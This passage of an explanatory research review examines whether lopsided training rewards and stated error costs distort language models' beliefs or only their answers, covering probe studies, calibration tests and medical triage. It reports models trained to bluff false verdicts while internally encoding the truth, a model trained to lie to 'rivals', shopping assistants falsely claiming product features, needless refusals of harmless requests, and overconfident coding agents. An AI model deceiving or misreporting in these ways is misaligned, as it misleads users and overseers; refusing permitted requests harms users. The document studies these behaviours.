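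Some errors go in the opposite direction from the one error management predicts. He and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with penalties for wrong answers, but it still answered far too readily on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of short factual questions. Its accuracy fell short of the requested level by an average of 38 percentage points.

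## What activations show when reward favours one verdict

Researchers can also check a model's activations for signs that a lopsided reward has changed its beliefs and not only its answers. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained small models with rewards that could be higher for a false verdict than for a true one. They then used a probe to test whether models that had stopped giving the true verdict still represented it.

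### Paying for an unchecked answer

Their main task is a logic puzzle. The model sees some facts, some rules for deriving new facts, and a goal, and must say whether the goal follows. It should support an answer of "derivable" with a proof and "underivable" with a list of everything that does follow. A program can check both the proof and the list. The researchers made each underivable puzzle by changing one item in one rule of a derivable puzzle, so the two kinds have the same length and number of rules.

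The reward is 1 for "derivable" with a valid proof, b for "derivable" without one, r for "underivable" with a correct list, and 0 for "underivable" with an incorrect list. On an underivable puzzle, a model that falsely answers "derivable" is therefore certain to earn b. Bottman and Oblomkov call this a bluff. The honest verdict earns r only if the list is correct. If the model gets the list right with probability p, honesty has the higher average reward when

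pr / b > 1.

The main model has 3 billion parameters and got the list right 77% of the time before reinforcement learning. With b at 0.6, honesty gets more reward only if r is above about 0.78. Below that, even a model that is certain the goal does not follow gets more reward by calling it derivable. This reward is an extreme case, because ordinary lopsided error costs favour the less harmful error only when the truth is uncertain.

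In a second task, two code models judged short Python functions, half of which contained a bug introduced by the researchers. The answer "correct" always earned 0.3, while "buggy" earned r if the model supplied an input on which the function failed. This scheme is modelled on ordinary software testing, which can reveal a bug but cannot prove that there are none. A third task used grade-school mathematics problems, and the guaranteed reward was for answering "I don't know".

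### Results on both sides of the threshold

At the start of training, the main model gave the honest verdict on about 99% of underivable puzzles. The table shows how often it did so at the end of training. In the control runs, the honest verdict earned r at random 77% of the time, whether or not the list was correct, so the average reward was the same at first.

| pr/b | Honest verdicts, checked lists | Honest verdicts, random pay |
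|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0% in every run | 0% |
| 0.93 | 76% and 35% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 68% to 85% in four runs | 0% to 1% in four runs |
| 1.07 | 94% and 96% | 87% |
| 3.00 | 100% | 100% |

In all three tasks, no run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse, which Bottman and Oblomkov define as 20% honest verdicts or fewer. Just below 1, the result depended on whether the program checked the lists. In nine pairs of runs below 1, across two difficulty levels, all nine runs rewarded at random collapsed, but only two of the nine checked runs did.

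Checking helped because it rewarded the model for writing better lists. When the ratio started at 0.95, the success rate p rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which lifted the ratio above 1. This is the race in the paper's title, in which the model has to improve at honest answers before bluffing replaces them. So two rewards that start with the same average can produce opposite biases.

The mathematics results resemble the collapses into abstention described earlier. With a penalty of about 0.6 for a wrong answer, two runs abstained on 1% and 3% of problems. With a penalty of about 9.4, both abstained on at least 99%, including every problem that the original model had solved in all eight attempts.

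#### Calling correct programs buggy

The code models show that too large a reward for the honest verdict can also cause errors:

| Model and pr/b | Buggy programs called buggy | Correct programs called correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 0.95 | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 2 | 74% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 | 93% | 45% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 0.95 | 3% | 100% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 2 | 66% | 78% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 3 | 87% | 52% |

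At a ratio of 3, the two models called about half of the correct programs buggy. Bottman and Oblomkov attribute this to parameters that the verdicts share. An update that makes the model more likely to call a buggy program buggy also makes it more likely to call a correct one buggy. They predicted from the gradients before training that this side effect would begin to dominate at a ratio of about 2.2.

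The decision threshold suggests a further reason. If q is the probability that a program has a bug, "buggy" earns q × p × r on average and "correct" earns b, so "buggy" is the better answer when q is above b / (pr). That threshold is one-half at a ratio of 2 and one-third at a ratio of 3. Compared with the Qwen model trained at 2, the one trained at 3 caught 19 more of every 100 buggy programs and wrongly flagged 34 more of every 100 correct ones. At the higher ratio, each extra catch gains about 0.6 points and each extra false alarm loses 0.3, so the gains slightly exceed the losses. The model could therefore be judging the chance of a bug accurately, with the false alarms coming from a decision bias. The probe results cannot test this because they cover only the logic puzzles.

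### What the probe found

Bottman and Oblomkov fitted their probe to the main model before reinforcement learning. It reads the activations at the end of the prompt, just before the model gives its verdict, and produces a score that is positive for "derivable" and negative for "underivable". It was 99% accurate on new puzzles. They then applied the probe unchanged to ten models that had collapsed into answering "derivable" almost every time.

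The probe still ranked derivable puzzles above underivable ones, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. But the scores of underivable puzzles had risen. They averaged between −18 and −9 in models that ended training honest, and between +2 and +13 in the collapsed models, where derivable puzzles averaged between +22 and +27. With its original cut-off of zero, the probe therefore classified 55% to 98% of underivable puzzles as derivable.

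A new probe fitted to each collapsed model was 97% to 99% accurate, so the activations still contained the information. Results were weaker on puzzles with longer proofs, where the original probe had been only 90% accurate and its AUROC in the collapsed models was about 0.90 to 0.95.

Bottman and Oblomkov conclude that the collapsed models were bluffing. They argue that the models still represented the truth after they stopped reporting it, because their activations still differed between derivable and underivable puzzles.

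#### The same scores as a sign of false belief

The scores are also consistent with distorted beliefs. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and distortion can leave that order unchanged. The walker with distorted beliefs described earlier, for example, still ranks every rustle correctly.

Bottman and Oblomkov do not establish that the derivable scores moved as far as the underivable ones, but a distorted belief need not shift every score equally. The probe is a logistic regression, so its scores are log-odds. A score of −9 means a probability of about 0.01% that the goal follows, and +2 means about 88%. If the probe measured the model's belief both before and after training, the model went from being nearly certain that these goals did not follow to thinking that they probably did. That would be a large belief distortion towards the more highly rewarded answer.

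The gradients also do not show whether the model was bluffing or held a false belief. Before training, an update on one puzzle moved the verdict on other puzzles by nearly the same amount, whether they were derivable or not. The researchers write that this is "as if it shifted one bias shared by both classes". They measured the effect on the verdict, and a shared bias towards saying "derivable" is as compatible with bluffing as with a false belief.

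### What a truth probe may be tracking

Both readings assume that the probe measures what the model takes to be true. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows that a probe may instead track the answer the task calls for. In the main experiment, the prompt states a secret value, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The reward teaches the model to tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite.

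Suppose a researcher fits a truth probe only on conversations with allies, where the true value and the expected answer are always the same. The researcher cannot tell from this data which of the two the probe has learned. In conversations with rivals, the two are always opposites, so a probe that tracks the expected answer will rank the cases backwards, even if the activations still encode the true value.

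This happened in a version of Gemma-2-9B that lied to rivals every time. At the model's final layer, the probe fitted on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation, with the true value as the label, scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the true value could still be read from them despite the first probe's low score. The second probe also had about twice as many examples, so including both kinds of conversation may not explain all of the improvement.

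Refitting a probe for each condition can also mislead. In an experiment with another model and a range of prompts, Jayabahu compared a probe refitted for one prompt with a probe fitted on a reference prompt and left unchanged. Both were 100% accurate on allies, but on rivals the refitted probe had an AUROC of 0.080, compared with 0.986 for the unchanged probe.

The puzzle probe has a similar weakness. Bottman and Oblomkov fitted it before reinforcement learning, when the main model nearly always gave the correct verdict, so the data could hardly separate the truth from the answer the model was about to give. The probe may have learned to measure how inclined the model was to say "derivable". The upward shift would then reflect only the model's new habit of bluffing.

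Such a probe could even keep a high AUROC. Suppose a collapsed model has a 99.9% chance of saying "derivable" about a derivable puzzle and a 98% chance of saying it about an underivable one. Its most likely verdict is always "derivable", but the probability of that verdict still separates the two kinds of puzzle. Researchers could test whether the probe tracks only this probability by comparing its scores with the probabilities that the model assigns to the two verdicts. If the probe still separated derivable from underivable puzzles when the model gave them the same probabilities, it would have to be detecting something else.

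The puzzles have one advantage over Jayabahu's main game, because the model has to work out the answer. In the main game, the prompt states the secret, so a probe can read a stored copy of it. Jayabahu also tried a version in which the model had to infer the secret by comparing two numbers, but no model reliably deceived rivals in it. The collapsed puzzle models are therefore better evidence that a model can work out the truth and then answer falsely.

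#### Information that the model may not use

Information in the activations might also not affect what a model does. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave models multi-step arithmetic problems and replaced the result of an earlier step with a wrong one. Probes detected the replacement with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five models tested, but the same probes were close to chance at predicting whether the error would make the final answer wrong.

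Jayabahu tested more directly whether the model uses the information the probe decodes, by adding the probe's direction to the activations while the model answered. In the Gemma model that always lied to rivals, the probe decoded the secret perfectly, but adding its direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. A larger push changed many more answers in another model. Jayabahu therefore claims only that a linear probe can recover the truth, not that the model has kept a belief that guides its behaviour.

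*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four criteria for calling an internal state a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use. It argues that accuracy and coherence are not enough, because many structures inside a model can satisfy them. The puzzle probe gives good evidence of accuracy in one narrow domain, but little evidence about the other three criteria.

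### Telling a bluff from a false belief

A direct test would ask the collapsed models to list everything that follows from the facts, without giving a verdict. If a model's lists were correct and left out the goal, it could evidently still work out the right answer. Researchers could then ask questions that depend on whether the goal follows, with rewards that do not favour "derivable". A bluffing model should answer these as well as it did before training, while a model that falsely believes the goal follows should answer them as if it did.

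Researchers who deliberately give models false beliefs have developed tests of this kind. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) check whether a model uses a false fact in practical tasks, works out its consequences, relies on it in rough numerical estimates, and defends it when challenged. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) also has models rate samples of their own output. A collapsed puzzle model could rate its own false verdicts in the same way.

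Sutradhar and Roger also translate activations into words while the model writes its answer, and count words such as "false" and "wrong". These words were common when the original model processed a false fact, but rare in models trained on many documents presenting the fact as true. Such words might also appear if a puzzle model is bluffing when it writes "derivable" about an underivable puzzle. If it instead believes the puzzle is derivable, they should be no more common than when it gives a true verdict.

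None of these tests would be decisive alone. Behaviour can reflect a learned habit of going along with a claim, and Sutradhar and Roger warn that a measure of belief becomes less trustworthy once training has rewarded good scores on it. Researchers could get stronger evidence by changing the activations to lower the probe's score for an underivable puzzle, then checking what else changed. If only the verdict changed, the score would probably represent a plan to answer. If the model also revised its lists and its answers to related questions, the score would look more like a belief.

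*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler version of the separate question to study shopping assistants trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people rate highly. The reward favoured telling customers that a product had the feature they wanted. When the assistant had information that the product lacked the feature, one model's rate of positive claims rose from 11.8% before training to 67.9% afterwards. When it had no information about the feature, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

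Liang and colleagues measured belief by asking the models a multiple-choice question about the feature and recording the probability they gave each option. After training, the models often claimed that a product had the feature even when this probability was low. The researchers conclude that training mainly weakened the models' commitment to reporting the truth. Their result supports a change in reporting more than a change in belief. However, the trained model also produces the multiple-choice probability, so this measure is closer to stated confidence than to an independent reading of the activations.

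### Refusing a request without judging it harmful

Safety training can also favour one verdict. If developers treat helping with a harmful request as much worse than refusing a harmless one, a model may learn to refuse too often. It might have learned to represent harmless requests as dangerous, or it might refuse them while still representing them as harmless.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found evidence for the second possibility. They examined activations at the last word or word fragment of the user's request and at the end of the prompt, after the formatting markers that follow the request. At each point, they compared harmless requests that a model had refused with both harmful requests it had refused and harmless requests it had accepted.

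Wrongly refused requests were generally closer to the harmless group at the end of the request, but closer to the refused group at the end of the prompt. Harmful requests that the model had accepted showed the reverse pattern. The activations thus seem to reflect harmfulness first and the coming response a little later. The position of a probe therefore matters. Bottman and Oblomkov read theirs at the end of the prompt, where the activations may mainly reflect the coming response.

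To test the difference causally, Zhao and colleagues added a question to each request, and the model had to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether the request could cause harm. They then pushed the activations for harmless requests in one of two directions. A push towards harmfulness changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", as if the model now classed the request as harmful. A push towards refusal generally left the answer at "No".

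The second result is harder to interpret because "No" can mean that the request is harmless but is also a typical refusal word. A reader raised a similar concern in the comments on the team's blog post, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, and the researchers replied that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by making the model produce words associated with refusing. The push towards harmfulness is therefore stronger evidence, because it made the model say "Certainly" where a refusal would have produced "No".

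Zhao and colleagues also found that further training a model to accept harmful requests had little effect on its representation of harmfulness. Training can evidently change how a model responds to a request without much changing how the model represents it. This makes it less likely that false beliefs are the general explanation for needless refusals.

A smaller distortion remains possible, because a model could overestimate the danger of a harmless request and still place it nearer to the harmless group than to the harmful one. The experiments did not vary the penalty for either error. Researchers could vary it and look for a shift in the activations at the end of the request, before the refusal signal appears.

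## Do stated probabilities move when only the stakes change?

Researchers can also look for belief distortion without reading a model's activations. They describe a case and ask for the probability of an event. Then, in a new conversation, they give the same description, add how bad each possible mistake would be, and ask for both the probability and a decision. The stakes are not evidence about the event, so a model that keeps them separate from its beliefs should give the same probability both times and let the stakes affect only its decision.

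Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, using six small Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. They took 200 cases from 20 public datasets on subjects such as loan defaults, hospital readmissions and machine failures. In one case, the model estimates the chance that a 27-year-old student who has passed none of nine courses will drop out. In the decision version, it also chooses whether to provide academic support. If unnecessary support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, providing support has the lower expected cost when the chance of dropping out is above about 9%.

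The researchers gave every case five pairs of costs. At one extreme a false negative cost ten times as much as a false positive, and at the other a tenth as much, so the thresholds ran from 9% to 91%. They also described each pair in eight ways, such as buying insurance, accepting a bet, or choosing between a flat fee and a larger payment that depends on the event. With two repetitions, there were 16,000 decision prompts for each prompting style.

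### How far the probabilities moved

A language model's answers vary even when the question stays the same, so its stated probabilities can move even if the stakes have no effect. To account for this, Yamin and colleagues averaged five probabilities given without error costs, measured the absolute difference between this average and the probability stated with each decision, and compared the result with the difference expected from chance. For example, if single answers have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a model with no distortion would still show an average difference of about 9 points. If the measured difference were 20 points, the excess would be √(20² − 9²), or about 18 points. They treat chance variation as a reference point because subtracting it cannot recover the exact distortion.

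When the models had to answer without written reasoning, their stated probabilities moved by 16 to 24 percentage points beyond sampling noise. Between a quarter and a half of their decisions also contradicted the probability they had stated in the same response, compared with half if they had decided by coin toss.

Step-by-step reasoning helped three of the larger models use the costs properly, and only 5% to 8% of their decisions then contradicted their stated probabilities. Reasoning was less reliable at keeping stated probabilities constant when the costs changed. Across the six models, the excess movement was 0.10 to 0.27 when the prompt asked for reasoning, with or without worked examples.

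### Movement without a direction

These figures are absolute, so they do not show whether the probabilities leaned towards the less costly error. Suppose three models each give an event a 40% chance before they see any costs:

| Model | Probability when misses cost ten times as much | Probability when false alarms cost ten times as much | Average movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leans towards the cheaper error | 60% | 20% | 20 points |
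| Leans towards the costlier error | 20% | 60% | 20 points |
| Becomes more alarmed by any mention of costs | 60% | 60% | 20 points |

Only the first model behaves as error management theory predicts, but all three get the same score.

The second pattern is plausible because some of the descriptions contain hints about how likely the event is. In one, a bookmaker offers a net win of 1,000 on a stake of 100. These terms put the decision threshold at 9%, but they also suggest that the bookmaker thinks the event is unlikely. A model that took the odds as evidence would lower its probability in the cases where error management predicts a rise. An insurance premium of 100 for a payout of 1,100 gives a similar hint. The descriptions that state only the ratio between the two costs avoid this problem.

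The size of the movement does not settle the question either. If a model kept its threshold at 0.5 and adapted only its beliefs, a cost ratio of ten would multiply or divide its odds by ten. A true 30% would become 81% when misses were costlier and 4% when false alarms were. Over the five cost pairs, that belief would move by about 27 points on average, not far above what the researchers measured.

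A direct test would compare the answers to the same case and description at opposite cost ratios, recording whether the stated probability rises or falls as well as by how much. The equal-cost prompts could then show how much of the movement comes from mentioning payoffs at all. The experiment already includes all the prompts needed for this.

### Training a model to hold its probability steady

Yamin and colleagues then fine-tuned the models by training them further on example answers. Each example gave the model's own cost-free probability and the action with the lower expected cost at that probability. After training on short answers without reasoning, the excess movement fell to between 0.02 and 0.12, even on subjects and payoff descriptions left out of training.

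The stated probabilities moved two to three times as much on new subjects as on familiar ones, while new payoff descriptions added at most 0.02 to the movement. New subjects had little effect on decisions, but the models still chose wrongly on 16% to 43% of prompts when training had left out a whole type of payoff. Shifting a probability and misapplying a cost therefore seem to be separate failures.

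The researchers adjusted only a small set of added parameters, which suggests that the models already had most of what they needed to report stable probabilities. But the researchers never used the true outcomes in training, so a fine-tuned model's probabilities could be stable and still badly calibrated. They also trained the stated number directly, so the model's internal estimate could still change with the stakes even when the stated number does not.

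### Larger models

Stronger models show less movement. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, used four medical diagnosis tasks, covering structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants. They compared how much each model's probabilities varied between repetitions of the same question with how much they changed when the question included error costs. The figures are root mean squared differences on a scale from 0 to 1:

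| Model | Same question repeated | Costs added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.10 | 0.22 |

The change in GPT-5 may be entirely noise. If the first column gives standard deviations, chance alone would make two separate answers differ by about 1.4 times those values, or 0.16 with minimal reasoning and 0.13 with high reasoning. The changes in DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout are larger than chance would explain on either reading of the column. These figures also don't show whether the probabilities rose or fell.

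In a companion paper, *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) told the same models that a squared-error penalty would apply to their probabilities. This is a proper scoring rule, so it gives no reason to lean in either direction. Llama's answers still changed much more than they did on repetition, so Llama may be sensitive to any change of wording. DeepSeek-R1's answers changed about as much as on repetition, but they moved further when the prompt contained error costs. Among these models, DeepSeek-R1 is therefore the most likely to have shifted because of the costs themselves.

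Even then, the costs may change only the probability a model states, not the belief that guides its decisions. If they changed that belief, a probability stated with the costs should predict decisions made under those costs better than one stated without them. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, the opposite was true for both GPT-5 settings and DeepSeek-R1, as the probabilities stated with costs left out more of the information about the disease that the decisions reflected. This is weak evidence, because a noisier report would also leave more out.

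### Whether stated beliefs account for actions

The test for missing information comes from *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of having a disease, then diagnoses 40 of them with it. If the disease is more common among those 40 than among the other 60, the model's decisions used information that its stated probability left out. The researchers also checked whether the model became more likely to diagnose the disease as its stated probability rose. Neither check requires an assumption about how the model weighs errors.

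All 16 combinations of model and medical task failed the first check, but the failures were small for the stronger models. Knowing the decision as well as the stated probability improved predictions of the true diagnosis by an average of about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 15% for Llama 4 Scout. Only Llama on the fever task clearly failed the second check.

A model can have distorted beliefs and still pass both checks. The walker with distorted beliefs would, because the distortion loses no information and keeps the cases in order. The checks can detect when a model's stated probabilities have little to do with its behaviour, but not when they are consistently too high.

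#### Bets against stated confidence

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, found much larger gaps in older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked each model for the probability of a future event from the forecasting site Metaculus. Then they gave it the site's probability as a market price and $100 to bet, and told it to bet in line with its beliefs. No model bet on the side its stated probability favoured in more than 79% of cases, and the GPT models bet on the opposite side more often than not.

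Some of these bets may reflect a misunderstanding of odds. If a model gives an event a 70% chance and the market gives it 85%, the profitable bet is against the event. A model that just backs the more likely outcome will bet on the event and be counted as inconsistent. Pal and colleagues first checked that the models could bet sensibly on a fair coin, and most of them could. But the two sides of a fair coin are equally likely, so that check would not show whether a model just backs the more likely outcome.

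In another experiment, models could use a search tool to look up the answers to trivia questions. They generally searched more when they were less confident, but the relationship was only moderate, and close to zero for some combinations of model and confidence measure. Across all the experiments, better-calibrated models were hardly more likely to act on their confidence.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes a similar gap when wrong answers carry heavy penalties. The models kept answering, although they could have avoided large losses by using a simple rule based on their own stated confidence to decide when to abstain. Error management predicts too much caution here, but the models showed too little. The problem also seems to lie in how they used their beliefs rather than in a distortion of the beliefs themselves.

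### One belief behind sixteen answers

When a study compares one stated probability with one action, any error in either looks like incoherence. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) instead asked nine models 16 questions about each case. They used 500 cases from each of three domains: screening for chronic kidney disease, forecasts of social science experiments, and the party game Werewolf, in which players try to identify a hidden enemy.

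Three of the questions asked how likely the event was, as a number, a range or a phrase such as "somewhat likely". The other 13 asked for decisions. One of these gave no guidance, four stated a probability threshold, four offered a bet, and four stated how much worse a false negative was than a false positive. The researchers matched the last three kinds, so that the same choice is correct with a threshold of 10%, a bet that wins 9 points or loses 1, or a false negative that is 9 times as bad as a false positive.

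They then tested whether a single number per case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, could predict all 16 answers. For a decision, their formula is

log-odds of acting = α + β × (log-odds of the belief),

where α and β are constants fitted to each question. The model is equally likely to act or not when the right-hand side is zero, so the recovered threshold has log-odds of −α/β. If α is 4.4 and β is 2, for example, the threshold is about 10%.

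For the most capable models, when the researchers inferred the single number from one group of answers and used it to predict the other, they ordered pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time. Adding a second number for each case did not improve the predictions. For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Predictions were much worse for weaker models.

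#### What a recovered threshold can hide

As in Castellano's model of mate choice, a uniform rise in belief has the same effect on decisions as a lower threshold. The recovered threshold therefore reflects both any distortion in belief and any change in the actual threshold.

It can still expose a model that counts the costs twice. Smolin and Wilder tied their belief scale to probabilities the models stated when given no costs. At a cost ratio of 9, double counting would give a recovered threshold of about 1.2%, as it did for the distorted walker. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models whose thresholds they plotted, came closest to the thresholds the prompts called for, which is evidence against double counting in that model.

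Weaker models deviated further, and their thresholds depended on the wording. These models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision in another form. The cost ratio was the same in each form, so lopsided costs cannot explain the difference, though aversion to gambling might.

Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's belief can change while it reasons. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write several separate lines of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each one. About half of the variation in the answers for a case came from differences between the lines of reasoning. Some apparent contradictions between beliefs and actions may therefore arise because researchers collect the two in separate conversations, where the model has reasoned differently.

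### Recovering the costs a model acts on

If a model's stated probabilities roughly guide its actions, researchers can infer the cost ratio that best explains its decisions. For example, a model that acts whenever it states a probability above 20% behaves as if a false negative were four times as bad as a false positive. The inferred ratio is only as trustworthy as the stated probabilities, because if they were all too high, the same decisions would imply a different ratio.

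The cost ratio a model reports predicts its decisions less well than the recovered ratio does. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, the ratios models reported for a task correctly predicted 24% to 58% of their decisions, while recovered ratios predicted 61% to 82%. The models tended to exaggerate how much worse they considered a missed disease than a false alarm.

The researchers also found that beliefs and costs were hard to change separately. When they put the true probability of the disease in the prompt, the models used it, but they also became less willing to defer the diagnosis, as if deferring cost more. Telling a model which costs to use usually moved its recovered ratio in the right direction, though sometimes by too little or too much. In a minority of settings, the ratio moved in the wrong direction, most often with DeepSeek-R1.

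Users seldom state any costs, and a model that decides anyway implicitly uses a cost ratio that nobody chose. Models may also fail to detect that costs are missing. When Yamin and colleagues withheld one or both costs from the six small models, they identified what was missing on only 11% to 43% of prompts, unless they could reason first or had training for the task.

#### Missed emergencies

Such hidden ratios matter most in medicine. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a test by Ramaswamy and colleagues of ChatGPT Health, a consumer health service released in early 2026. In the test, the service read descriptions of patients written by doctors and recommended how soon each should seek care. It sent only about 48% of the emergencies to an emergency department, and told some people with life-threatening conditions to see a doctor within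 a day or two. It also sent about 10% of the other patients to an emergency department unnecessarily.

The service might have failed to recognise the emergencies, or recognised them but set too high a threshold for referral. The researchers had no access to its internal probabilities, so they studied GPT-5-mini, the model that reportedly powered it, and five others, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Fable 5. In one conversation they asked for the probability that the patient needed emergency care, and in another for a decision.

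With high reasoning, the four models in the main comparison ranked emergencies above other cases almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.99. By default, the three models other than GPT-5-mini caught 94% to 100% of emergencies and unnecessarily referred 12% to 28% of non-emergency patients. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals.

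The main comparison used 576 descriptions, of which 64 were emergencies. Each original description appeared in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and sex, so the 64 emergencies come from only four original cases. A larger set of 1,248 descriptions, in which less clear-cut cases also counted as emergencies, gave a somewhat lower AUROC of 0.88 to 0.94.

Yamin and colleagues conclude that an implicit preference against unnecessary referrals explains much of the problem, but not all of it, because the service caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would allow at the same rate of false alarms. They could not reproduce the service, since that version is no longer available and OpenAI has not disclosed its instructions and safeguards.

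A model can rank patients well and still give every patient too low a probability. Suppose a model's odds are always five times too small. It will give a patient with a 40% chance of needing emergency care a probability of about 12%. With a cost ratio of 5, the threshold for referral is about 17%, so the model will not refer the patient, even though it ranks patients perfectly and weighs the errors as instructed. Most of the models were poorly calibrated on these cases.

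When the prompts stated no costs, the cost ratios recovered from the models' decisions implied that the models treated missed emergencies as worse than unnecessary referrals, and in some cases much worse. If ChatGPT Health weighed errors in a similar way, underestimated danger would explain its missed emergencies better than a reluctance to refer.

The question also mixes facts with values. The researchers asked for the probability that the patient "genuinely" needed to be admitted to the emergency room. Whether someone needs emergency care depends partly on how bad it would be to wait, so a model could factor the harm of missing an emergency into its answer without making a mistake. A purely factual question, such as whether the patient will stop breathing within 24 hours, would better separate facts from values.

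#### How closely decisions followed stated costs

Yamin and colleagues also gave each model seven cost ratios, from 1:100 to 100:1, and compared them with the ratios implied by its decisions. GPT and DeepSeek models that could reason before answering closely followed the requested ratios over most of the range. Without reasoning, GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly changed their thresholds. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 always adjusted in the right direction, but by less than instructed.

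These results fit the explanation that costs change only the models' decision threshold better than the explanation that costs change both the threshold and the belief. The recovered ratios were calculated from probabilities that the models stated before seeing any costs, so counting the costs twice would make these ratios more extreme than the requested ones, but the Claude models' ratios were less extreme. As with Smolin and Wilder's thresholds, a model could still produce the right decisions by changing its beliefs and leaving its threshold alone. To rule that out, the researchers would have had to ask for the probability again after stating the costs.

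A hospital can use the same remedy whichever explanation is right. Yamin and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold from a sample of cases that local doctors have reviewed. If the model's probabilities are too low, the best threshold for that sample will also be lower, and software can apply it to new cases.

### Costs in the prompt and costs in training

Error management theory concerns costs that last long enough to shape a mind, while all these experiments changed the costs within a prompt. They come closer to testing Fox's proposal that people can adjust their beliefs to the situation. These experiments could completely miss a lasting distortion. Suppose a model had learned from heavy penalties for missed fraud to give a 40% chance of fraud to payments that are fraudulent 5% of the time. If it stated 40% both before and after seeing the costs, its measured belief distortion would be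 zero.

None of the studies varied the costs used in training. The fine-tuned models come closest, but they were all trained on the same mix of five cost pairs, which did not reward leaning in either direction. Running the same test on models trained with different penalties, such as those of Mohamadi and colleagues, could show whether training distorts a model's beliefs or changes how it responds to stakes. If training had distorted their beliefs, the models' probabilities would already differ before any costs appeared. If the probabilities differed only afterwards, training would have changed the response to stakes.

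## Calibration of released models and agents

Outsiders seldom know which rewards and penalties a developer used in training. They can measure a released model's biases, but they can't vary the error penalties that might have caused them. They have found biases in both directions. Coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run commands until they finish a task, greatly overestimate their chances of success. The safeguards around some chat models block harmless questions.

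### Agents' forecasts of their own success

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, to agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. A second agent using the same model estimated the chance that the first would succeed. Before the work began, this forecaster could read the task and the existing code but could not run anything. During the work it saw the first agent's steps so far, and afterwards it saw the finished code. In a variation on the last test, the researchers told it to hunt for bugs before giving an estimate. The table gives average forecasts in per cent:

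| Model | Actual success | Before | A quarter through | Halfway | Three-quarters through | After | After hunting for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35 | 70 | 67 | 63 | 47 | 73 | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22 | 99 | 87 | 80 | 67 | 77 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 | 64 | 58 | 37 | 17 | 61 | 47 |

The forecasts were far too high both before and after the work, and they barely separated successes from failures. Before the work, the AUROC was 0.62 for GPT, 0.64 for Claude and 0.53 for Gemini. It was slightly lower for all three after the work, when the forecaster could read the finished code, but with so few tasks the decline could be due to chance.

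The errors were also lopsided. Of the forecasts for failed tasks, 62% put the chance of success at 70% or higher, while only 11% of the forecasts for successful tasks put it below 30%. Any forecaster that gives high numbers to everything would produce the same pattern, so it isn't clear evidence of a lean towards one kind of error.

Confidence fell during the work, and Claude's ended below its success rate. Claude's growing doubt did not predict failure, since its confidence fell by 46 points on tasks that the agent went on to solve and by 38 points on tasks that it failed. The forecaster was instructed at this stage to consider signs of confusion, which may have lowered its estimates.

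Hunting for bugs reduced calibration error for all three models, from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. But GPT's estimates fell by 11 points on successful tasks and 12 on failed ones, so the hostile review lowered them without better separating successes from failures. Claude's and Gemini's estimates fell more on failed tasks than on successful ones, which suggests that the review found some real bugs, although neither difference was statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues reduced GPT's calibration error much further, to 0.01, by applying a standard statistical correction to its original estimates. Because those estimates hardly distinguished successful tasks from failed ones, the corrected ones must mostly lie close to 35% and, like the constant weather forecast described earlier, are calibrated but of little use.

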